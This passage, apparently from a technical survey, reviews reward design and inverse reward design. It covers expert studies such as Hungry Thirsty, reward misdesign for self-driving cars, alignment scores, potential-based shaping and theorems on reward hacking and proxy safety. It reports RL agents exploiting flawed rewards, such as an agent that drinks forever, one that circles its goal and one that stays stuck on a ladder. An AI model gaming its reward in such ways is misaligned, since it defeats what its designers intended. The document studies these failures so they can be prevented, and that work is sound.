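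A more recent method, from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), starts with a person's demonstrations and identifies the features the person paid too little attention to. The robot discards what it inferred about those features, keeps the rest, and uses information gain to choose pairs of trajectories to ask about. It also explains which feature it is unsure about, so the person knows what to look at. In simulation, resetting the beliefs this way improved results by 13 percent after five questions, compared with standard information-gain questions.

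The experimenters tested both parts with 12 people and a simulated robot arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. After ten questions per task, resetting the beliefs and giving the explanation each significantly improved the inferred reward (both p < 0.001), and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the experimenters told the robot which features were neglected, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify them itself.

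Directing attention has a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but results then declined. If Alice thinks only about overnight flights, she will always choose the daytime flight, and the robot will never learn whether she would pay $2 or $20 for it. One participant likewise did not know how much weight to give the named feature relative to the others.

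Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, keep such trade-offs in the question by asking for a choice between imagined outcomes that differ in at most two features, such as fewer critical cases under a strict lockdown or more under a milder one. This requires no planning, though some of the outcomes may be impossible. The answers in their experiments came from a known reward or a language model, so the experiments did not test whether people can judge impossible outcomes.

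Shi and Knox also construct hypothetical pairs, choosing each one to cut the region of possible weights roughly in half. For a given precision, the number of questions needed then grows only slightly faster than the number of weights. But they treat every answer as certain, so one mistaken answer from Alice can permanently exclude her true weights.

### Searching for environments where the reward fails

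The robot can also get the missing information without making Alice choose between two flights she doesn't want. It could show her the later list, with a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight, both nonstop. One of them is the flight she wants, and she would see that her finished reward picks the other. The differences in value are the same as in the forced choice, 1 point one way and 2 points the other. If Alice had the same two rewards to choose from, her answer would again provide 0.30 bits.

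He and Dragan take this approach in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. They model reward design as a decision problem for the robot, in which each action proposes an environment and the designer responds with a reward. The aim is for the robot to do well after deployment, but the environments it will meet then are unknown. The robot therefore only chooses the most informative next proposal and doesn't plan further ahead.

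This search tends to find failures even though the robot doesn't look for them directly. An environment is informative only if plausible rewards lead to different behavior there, and where they do, the current reward has a good chance of being wrong. In their driving simulation, He and Dragan divided the current reward's regret in each proposed environment by its average regret in deployment. This ratio was highest for the environments chosen by information gain. Crowded roads, which look more difficult, often led to problems that earlier revisions had already fixed.

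A common alternative in industry is to search for situations where the robot breaks a rule from a fixed list. But this would not have caught the near misses in He and Dragan's study with experts. Rules can also have exceptions. For example, braking hard is uncomfortable but sometimes right.

The approach can also help when a designer has left out a feature. If Alice's reward had no term for overnight flights, she could add one after seeing the program choose badly. The program would then recalculate its posterior over the larger set of weights, using every reward she had written so far.

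The search takes a lot of computation because the robot has to plan for each sampled reward in each candidate environment. With 100 of each, one proposal requires solving 10,000 planning problems. Mindermann and colleagues' robot would plan only 100 times for a pool of 100 rewards, since its environment never changes.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. The robot samples a varied set of plausible rewards and plans the best trajectory for each in a candidate environment. It then finds the pair of trajectories whose comparison would be most informative. An outer search repeats this for other environments, for instance by changing grass to gravel on a delivery route. Because each trajectory is the best for some plausible reward, the person's choice between two trajectories works much like a choice between two rewards.

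In a test of the method, 25 people answered six questions for each task. The table shows the median correlation between the inferred and true rewards.

| Method | Objects on a table | Delivery route |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the current best guess, in one environment | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The differences between CRED and the other methods were statistically significant, except for the comparison with random environments in the table task. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer. But the experimenters had told them what to prefer, such as avoiding asphalt roads, so they didn't have to work out their own preferences while answering.

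## How experts write rewards: the Hungry Thirsty study

Inverse reward design assumes that designers rarely make mistakes that would lead to much worse behaviour in the training environment, but most tests of the method used simulated designers or asked people to reproduce a given behaviour. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice by watching reinforcement learning experts write rewards for a task with a known measure of success.

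They also asked 24 practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward. Twenty-two (92 percent) had used trial and error, writing a reward, training an agent with it and revising it based on the results. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving, and seven because the agent had found a loophole. Many revisions were therefore meant to help the algorithm learn rather than to describe the task more accurately.

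### The task and its four reward numbers

The Hungry Thirsty task comes from the same paper by Singh and colleagues as the experiment with the boxes. An agent spends 200 steps in a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. At each step it moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

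A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the true measure written as a reward, the best reward that Singh and colleagues found for a version of the task without a time limit, and the rewards that two participants in Booth and colleagues' study submitted.

| Reward | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Not hungry, thirsty | Not hungry, not thirsty |
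|---|---|---|---|---|
| True measure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Singh and colleagues' best | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Participant P23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Participant P25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |

### The same rewards in different learning settings

Before studying the experts, Booth and colleagues tested whether a good reward stays good when the learning algorithm changes. They gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1 and left out some combinations that obviously fail. They then trained agents ten times with each of the remaining 5,196 rewards, using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring.

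They varied two of its settings. The learning rate controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. The discount factor controls how much later rewards count. At 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts for 90 percent of its value, while at 0.5 it counts for 0.1 percent. For each setting, they ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger over all of training, then compared the rankings.

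| Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. At 0.07, a reward that beats another in the first setting also beats it in the second only about 54 percent of the time.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 107 rewards that their participants had tried, using Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks (A2C, DDQN and PPO). The correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In the most extreme case, agents trained on the reward (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1) averaged about 46 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN and practically none with A2C. In 30 further runs, the gap narrowed to about 28 steps against 3.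 Some narrowing is expected when researchers retest a case chosen for being extreme, but the difference was still statistically significant.

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats another reward in the learning settings where the designer tested it but does worse across a wider range of settings. The low correlations show that this could easily happen. They probably overstate the risk somewhat, because each reward's average comes from only ten runs, and the resulting noise lowers the correlations. The scores also cover all of training, so a reward can rank low because the agent learns slowly, even if the agent would eventually behave well.

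The reward (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5) did well in many settings. It won at a discount factor of 0.99 and did at least as well as the winners at 0.8 and 0.5. This reward is a rescaled version of the true measure, since it gives every hungry state one value and every other state a higher one. But even an accurate description of the goal may not suit every algorithm. The true measure itself was the best of the 107 rewards with both A2C and PPO but did much worse with DDQN, and at the higher learning rate a different reward beat the rescaled version by over 40 percent.

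### Thirty experts and an hour each

Booth and colleagues then recruited 30 people from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. To count as an expert, a person had to have research experience with reinforcement learning or have passed a course that covered it in depth.

Each participant had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and to train at least three agents. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. Participants could see the true score during training. They earned $40, with a $10 bonus if their final choices produced one of the ten best agents. The first 12 people struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the team gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

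The experimenters asked for a reward that would work wherever the food and water were. To check each submitted reward, they calculated its best policy and compared that policy's true score with the true score of the best policy for the true measure. In the easier layouts, where food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83 percent) passed, but only 14 (47 percent) passed when food and water were in opposite corners.

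Almost all participants added reward shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true measure alone. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average and didn't always choose the best one. P20 first tried (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1) but submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100). When the experimenters trained a standard DDQN agent with each reward, the first led to about 28 steps without hunger per episode and the second to almost none.

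Booth and colleagues count 15 of 22 participants (68 percent) as having overfitted their rewards in this way. The 22 are those who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. A participant counted as having overfitted if an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is generous, and a stricter one, based on the average over all three algorithms, gives 46 percent. Neither uses the participant's own algorithm and settings, so the figures show that many people discarded a reward that worked better in these tests, but not that the one they kept worked better for them.

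### Why the agent stays at the water

P23's reward works when food and water are in adjacent corners and fails when they are in opposite corners. A calculation shows why. In the hardest 4 × 4 layout, the food is 9 steps from the water. If the agent gets from the water to the food before it becomes thirsty, it can eat for ten steps on average before thirst returns.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
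|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Eat | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Eat once more, as thirst sets in | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 14.05 |
| Stay at the water and keep drinking | 29 | 0.5 | 14.5 |

Even a successful trip earns slightly less than staying at the water, and most trips fail because the chance of walking 9 steps without getting thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39 percent. If we include trips on which the agent gets thirsty and has to turn back, leaving the water earns about 0.39 per step, compared with 0.5 for staying. The best policy for this reward is therefore to keep drinking and never eat, which scores zero on the true measure.

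When the food and water are in adjacent corners, they can be as little as 3 steps apart. The agent then gets from the water to the food without becoming thirsty 73 percent of the time, and leaving the water earns about 0.62 per step. With the same four reward values, the agent now goes to the food.

P25's reward makes the water even more attractive in the hardest layout. Staying at the water for 29 steps earns 8.7, while a successful trip of the same length earns only 2.65, mainly because each hungry and thirsty step on the way back subtracts a full point. If both hungry states had the same value, the agent would lose nothing by leaving the water and would gain from every bite.

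### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

P25 explained that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1, and being both is worst, so it gets −1. P25 considered thirst worse than hunger and chose the other two values accordingly.

Booth and colleagues sorted what participants said into themes and found that 83 percent reasoned about how good each state is compared with the others. But a learning algorithm adds up the rewards over the whole episode, so it also matters how long the agent can stay in a state. Only 30 percent of participants said anything that took this into account. Booth and colleagues consider the failure to do so the main cause of invalid rewards.

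The two ways of thinking are easy to confuse because not being thirsty is useful in this task, since it lets the agent eat later. The algorithm already counts that benefit when the agent eats, so a designer who also rewards the agent for not being thirsty counts it twice. If the food is far away, the agent can collect this extra reward without ever eating.

Knowing about the problem did not always prevent it. P23 submitted a reward function that gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty and a penalty for being both hungry and thirsty. Yet P23 remarked that the positive reward was a bad idea and that the penalty made it worse, because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food.

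### Consequences for the designer model

Booth and colleagues point out that the rewards that work in some layouts and fail in others support Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' view that a written reward is evidence to read in context. Suppose a robot knows that P23 was thinking of adjacent corners. In those layouts, P23's reward and the true measure lead to equally good behaviour, so the robot has reason to consider both when the food is in the opposite corner.

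But the robot has to identify the right context. The experimenters asked for a reward that works in every layout, and a robot that treated all of those layouts as the training environment would conclude that P23 wanted an agent that never eats when the food is far away. A record of the layouts P23 saw during training would be a better guide than the instructions. The program picked a new layout for each training run, and food and water were in opposite corners in 4 of the 12 possible layouts. Someone who trained three agents, the minimum, had a 30 percent chance of never seeing opposite corners.

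The results fit less well with the assumption that serious mistakes are rare and otherwise random. In the hardest 4 × 4 layout, an agent following the best policy is not hungry for about 45 of the 200 steps, while an agent that stays at the water is always hungry. Even with a β of 0.1 per step, the designer model makes any single reward that keeps the agent at the water only about 1 percent as likely as any single reward that leads to the best policy. Yet 16 of the 30 experts wrote a reward that fails when food and water are farthest apart. Some of them may not have considered that layout, but ranking states is a mistake that many people make, and it shifts the reward values they write in a predictable direction.

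Lowering β further would make the robot treat such mistakes as more likely, but it would then learn less from every reward, including the good ones. It would do better with a designer model that accounts for this mistake by treating the numbers partly as ratings of states. Booth and colleagues suggest studying people's systematic errors and extending inverse reward design to account for them.

The written reward also depends on the algorithm the designer used. If P20 chose large numbers because they seemed to speed up one algorithm, their size is weak evidence of what P20 wanted. The robot needs information about which algorithm the designer was watching, since the same reward can produce an agent that eats regularly with DDQN and one that hardly ever eats with A2C. Inverse reward design can account for this in its model of how an agent behaves under each proxy, but the calculation would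 be slow. Training one agent with a neural network took 3 to 11 minutes in this small task, so doing it for 1,000 alternative rewards would take at least 50 hours on one machine.

Booth and colleagues recommend that practitioners write two rewards, one that defines the task and one that helps the algorithm learn. This would also give a robot clearer evidence of what people want, because it could infer that from the first reward alone.

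Their study covers one task with only four numbers to set, and many of the participants were students. The task is also unusual because it has a known measure of success. In many real tasks, working out what counts as success is a large part of the problem.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Driving is a task of this kind, because a good drive must balance safety, speed, comfort, the law and the interests of people outside the car. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They examined ten in detail and usually had to write to the researchers for missing information. They applied eight checks to the rewards. Failing any of the first five indicates a flaw, and failing any of the last three is a warning sign.

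| Check | What to look for | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of for outcomes | Clear shaping in 13 of 19 papers |
| Wrong preferences | A higher total for behaviour that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Wrong risk tolerance | Acceptance of more risk than people would tolerate | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Bad learned behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, one milder one |
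| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but are not in the reward | 10 of 10 rewards |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the agent does well | 8 of 8 design processes |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the learning problem | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping terms included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. Staying centred and keeping to one lane usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Of the papers the team examined in detail, eight used shaping, and none of those kept it separate from the reward that defined the task.

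For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards they could test gave the car that crashes a higher total. Knox gives a simple example in his lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. A car that earns 1 point for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 point when it crashes ends with 3 points, while the parked car has none. As with the rewards for Hungry Thirsty, each number looks sensible by itself, and the problem appears only when one adds them up.

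The third check asks how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. With G for the total reward of a drive and p for the probability of arriving safely, the break-even point satisfies:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a safe arrival is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The break-even probability of a safe arrival is then 5/6, so driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once for every five safe arrivals. To lower that limit to one crash per 1,000 safe arrivals, a crash would have to be worth −10,000.

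Knox and colleagues converted the break-even points into kilometres per collision and compared them with rough estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still break even. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where this standard doesn't apply. The team also added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training.

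A large crash penalty might teach an untrained agent never to drive at all, since its first attempts are bound to go badly. Knox and colleagues say researchers can avoid this by starting with a better policy, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The smaller penalty would be a temporary aid to learning and would not define the task.

These rewards are another reason to consider the context. Taken literally, most of them imply an alarming tolerance for crashes. But all eight research teams that described their design process adjusted the reward until the algorithm learned to drive satisfactorily. They probably never had to decide how dangerous a car must be before it should stay parked, so their rewards are weak evidence of how much risk they would accept on a real road. The problem seems to have persisted, since *A Review of Reward Functions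 for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that driving research still puts too little emphasis on reward design.

### Checking a reward against a ranking

Comparing a crash with a parked car tests a reward on a single pair of outcomes. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the alignment score from the two studies by Muslimani and colleagues, extends this to many pairs. The full formula, which allows for ties, is:

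coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs ordered the same way by the reward and in the person's ranking, and Q is the number ordered in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The coefficient compares total rewards, so it can reveal the mistake the experts made in Hungry Thirsty. In the hardest layout, P23's reward gives 14.05 points to a successful trip and 14.5 to staying at the water. Anyone who ranks the two by how much the agent eats will put the trip first, which disagrees with the reward's ranking and lowers the coefficient.

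Muslimani and colleagues set their 2025 study in Hungry Thirsty and drew on the rewards that Booth and colleagues' experts had written, including some that rank states. The coefficient raised practitioners' success at choosing between rewards from 65 to 93 percent. In a third condition, participants also saw a chart comparing the two rankings, which raised success only to 95 percent. Average mental workload, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 with the rewards alone to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the chart.

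Choosing took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The timing also leaves out ranking the example runs, which a program did using the true measure but an expert would have to do in practice. A dozen well-chosen runs may be enough, since scores based on 12 runs correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200.

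In the 2026 study, Muslimani and colleagues had practitioners tune the reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. They randomly assigned six to work with the coefficient and five to work without it. One of the researchers had acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Both groups could also see the total reward that their current weights gave each clip, so the groups differed only in whether they had the coefficient as a summary score.

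Participants with the coefficient had a landing rate of 63 percent, compared with 20 percent for those without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.042). They also reported 30 percent less workload. The groups were so small that one person could change the result considerably. The average and standard error for the group without the coefficient are both 0.20, as they would be if one person's reward led to a landing every time and the other four people's rewards never did.

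Muslimani and colleagues then removed the manual tuning and had a program learn the weights from all 148 judgements. The coefficient jumps whenever two clips swap places, which makes it hard to optimise directly, so they replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α × (R₁ − R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips, y is 1 if the expert preferred the first clip and −1 if they preferred the second, and α controls how sharply the score responds to differences. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so a few mistaken judgements cannot dominate the result.

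With the learned weights, the lander landed on the pad in 70 percent of runs, about as often as with the weights people had set using the coefficient and significantly more often than with those they had set without it. The usual method of learning from preferences reached 50 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference from the 70 percent. With its standard reward, the lander landed on the pad in every run.

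The two learning methods differed more clearly in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Each method used 1,429 pairs of drives, labelled by which drive was faster, to learn how much to reward progress along the track. Soft-TAC gave progress a weight of 7.0 and the usual method gave it 0.5, because a group of pairs that the reward could not rank correctly lowered the usual method's weight. Cars trained with the Soft-TAC reward averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, compared with 277.7 seconds for the usual method and 276.0 for the game's default reward.

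## What a written reward cannot reveal: mathematical results

Even a designer who made no mistakes would leave the robot unsure what the designer wants, because the robot learns from the behaviour that a written reward leads to, and many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. The table lists four changes to a reward that never alter the best policy in the training environment. The first two are also harmless in other environments, but the other two can ruin the robot's behaviour in a new one.

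| Change to the reward | Best policy in training | Best policy in a new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Same | Same |
| Add potential-based shaping | Same | Same |
| Change the weight of a feature that is absent from training | Same | Can change if the feature appears |
| Shift reward between an action's chance outcomes, keeping the average | Same | Can change if the odds change |

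### Shaping that cancels out

Rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal can keep it from reaching the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) recall an agent that was rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its goal. It learned to circle the goal without ever reaching it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When an action a takes the robot from s to s′, the designer adds the change in potential:

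new reward(s, a, s′) = reward(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over T steps, the discounted additions come to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. With γ below one, the term for the last state goes to zero as T grows. If the task has an end state, the designer sets its potential to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on where the robot starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their order stays the same.

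Suppose the delivery robot starts 5 metres from its target, the potential is minus the distance to the target, and there is no discounting. The robot gains a point for each metre it moves closer and loses one for each metre it moves away, so circling the target adds nothing and every route that reaches it adds 5 points. The score for the short route across the grass rises from −1 to 4 and the score for the long route from 2 to 7, so the long route still scores 3 points more.

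Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except positive scaling, may make the robot choose worse actions unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Inverse reward design needs no special rule for this kind of shaping, because a shaping term in the true reward would cancel in the normalising constant, just as a fixed amount of a feature does. Shaping does affect learning, however. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how much it helps depends on the learner's initial estimates, and that adding a constant to all the potentials can make it work better.

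### Which gaps matter somewhere new

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much of a reward each kind of evidence can reveal. It treats a source of evidence as a function from rewards to data. If two rewards produce the same data, the robot cannot tell them apart, however much data it collects. This ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if all the indistinguishable rewards give the same result there.

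One of their theorems assumes, as inverse reward design does, that a person chooses better actions exponentially more often. Unlimited records of this person's behaviour determine the reward except for potential-based shaping, shifts of reward between chance outcomes, and the rewards for anything the person could not reach, such as lava if the training environment has none.

A change in the odds of different outcomes can cause trouble even if the robot has seen every outcome before. Suppose a shortcut leads to dry ground half the time and to mud half the time. The owner's reward is 0 for dry ground and −2 for mud, an average of −1. A reward of −6 for dry ground and +4 for mud has the same average, so it makes the shortcut equally attractive. If the shortcut is muddy 90 percent of the time in the rainy season, its average falls to −1.8 under the owner's reward but rises to +3 under the other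 one.

With other pairs of numbers, the shortcut could have any value in the rainy season and still average −1 in training. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds for every action whose odds differ between the two environments, and for all of them at once, so evidence with this ambiguity gives no guarantee in the new environment.

The result requires a reward that can vary with where an action happens to lead, and the ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action. Using a weighted sum of terrain features also limits the ambiguity, because the same mud weight applies everywhere. A second training path that is muddy 10 percent of the time would be worth −0.2 under the owner's reward and −5 under the other, so a designer's choices could distinguish the two. Varied training environments can therefore help handle changes in the odds of mud.

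### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A designer might hope to write a proxy that is incomplete but still safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examine when this is possible. They count two rewards as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies π and π′ in opposite ways:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

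J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected totals under the two rewards. The rewards are unhackable if no policy has a higher J₁ but a lower J₂ than another policy. A tie under one of the rewards does not count as a disagreement. When the rewards are unhackable, improving a policy by the proxy can never make it worse by the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in importance can also be unhackable or hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks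 cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone.

These proxies are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the proxy for attic and bedroom becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns an average of 0.5 under both the true reward and this proxy. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

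The main theorem generalises this. It applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions and no unreachable states, and to rewards that depend only on the current step. The set of policies must also contain an open set, meaning roughly that it includes some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. Under these conditions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them gives every policy in the set the same score. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second case.) A useful proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

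A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in visit counts raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. An open set leaves room for a small change in any direction, including this one.

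Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, since both sets still contain open sets. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward there is a second, non-constant reward that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this result, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. In the simplest case, a set of two policies, any two rewards that each assign the policies different values must order them either the same way or in opposite ways.

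Such a small set can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected reward is unhackable relative to two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the corrected reward. This guarantee is much weaker, but it covers the comparison that matters most when deciding whether to deploy the new policy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows that a robot with the right reward and a slightly wrong model of the world will rank some policies backwards. It then considers a looser standard that ignores small disagreements. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the model assigns at most 1 percent of the probability to the wrong next states, and the robot effectively plans up to 11 steps ahead. Then no policy that beats another by more than 1 point in the model loses to it by more than 1 point in reality.

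The strict definition also limits what the original theorem means in practice. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition counts harmless disagreements, such as when a dishwashing robot's proxy fails to reward solving climate change. The robot is very unlikely to find a policy that does so while learning to wash dishes. Nearly every proxy is hackable, but a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking, so a designer cannot tell from the label alone which proxies are dangerous. The theorem applies equally to a single reward that a robot has inferred, such as a posterior mean. The researchers recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

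### A small reward for loading the parcel

Marklund and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which a tiny error does the maximum damage. Their abstract environment has three states, which could represent a delivery robot waiting for an order, loading the parcel and delivering it. An order arrives with probability 0.01 at each step. The reward is 0 for waiting, −1 for loading and 100 for delivering. The robot can stay in the loading bay indefinitely, but after each delivery it goes back to waiting.

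A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer writes +1 for loading instead of −1, to encourage the robot. Under this written reward, a full round earns 101 points, or 0.99 per step, but staying in the loading bay earns 1 per step. The best policy for the written reward is therefore to load forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible in this environment.

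In general, with ε for the probability of an order, the robot never delivers if the written reward for loading exceeds that for waiting and also satisfies:

loading > (waiting + ε × delivering) / (1 + ε)

In the example, the threshold is 0.99. The rarer the orders, the smaller the bonus that ruins the behaviour.

Marklund and colleagues describe the error as confusing reward with value. The value of a state is the future reward expected from it, compared with the long-run average. Loading has a negative reward but a high value, because a delivery follows. They consider written rewards that mix the two. In this example, a mixture with just over 2 percent value is enough to stop all deliveries. They prove that any share of value, however small, also stops all deliveries if deliveries are valuable enough and orders rare enough.

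Potential-based shaping would have avoided the problem, because the robot would have received the bonus on entering the loading bay, lost it on leaving, and received nothing extra for staying.

The theorem covers only this one environment, and real rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. But the researchers find that the error is dangerous elsewhere when the robot cannot return often to high-reward states and can easily remain in a state with high value but low reward. Both conditions held when an agent learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward based on human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top rung indefinitely. The experts' agents that kept drinking in Hungry Thirsty were stuck in much the same way.

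Knowing the training environment can help a lot here. If the designer tested the robot in a busy depot where an order was always waiting, the robot would have delivered parcels at any loading reward below 50. A robot that knew this would treat the written +1 as very weak evidence that loading is good in itself. If it took the +1 literally instead, it would work well in the busy depot but stop delivering in a quiet one.

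### How much a fixed reward would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer must supply before a very capable agent can safely maximise the resulting reward. They consider rewards that depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. True rewards lie between −1 and 1.

*Learning What People Want from the Reward They Write Down* defines catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. Such a policy is useless but fairly harmless, like a robot that falls over and lies there. The second, V̄, is the average true reward when a capable agent maximises the best reward someone could choose with the same lack of knowledge. This is much worse, because the agent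 competently rearranges the world to pursue an arbitrary goal. An outcome is catastrophic on average if the true reward falls below a threshold V† between these baselines.

The main theorem applies to a proxy that keeps the agent at or above the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward. On the right, p describes the most attainable outcome. It is the probability that a capable agent aiming for that outcome would reach it, averaged over the environments the agent might face. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. D measures how different two probabilities are:

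D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent knows the environment and maximises the expected proxy reward exactly.
- Once we know the true reward, the proxy provides no further information about the environment.
- The true reward is independent of what the agent is able to bring about.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another and follow the same distribution.

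A simplified case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups and only one group will be attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. To be safe, the designer has to make a safe outcome rank first in nearly every group, which takes separate information for each group.

With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are also extraordinarily rare, as Marklund and colleagues argue they are. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is the agent's entire stream of future observations, and describing one might take terabytes. Doing so for millions or billions of contingencies would be infeasible. But nobody has measured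 these quantities for a real system.

Whatever a robot computes from a designer's message contains no more information about the true reward than the message does. As long as the assumptions hold, a robot that infers a reward once and then maximises it is therefore subject to the same bound as one that takes the message literally.

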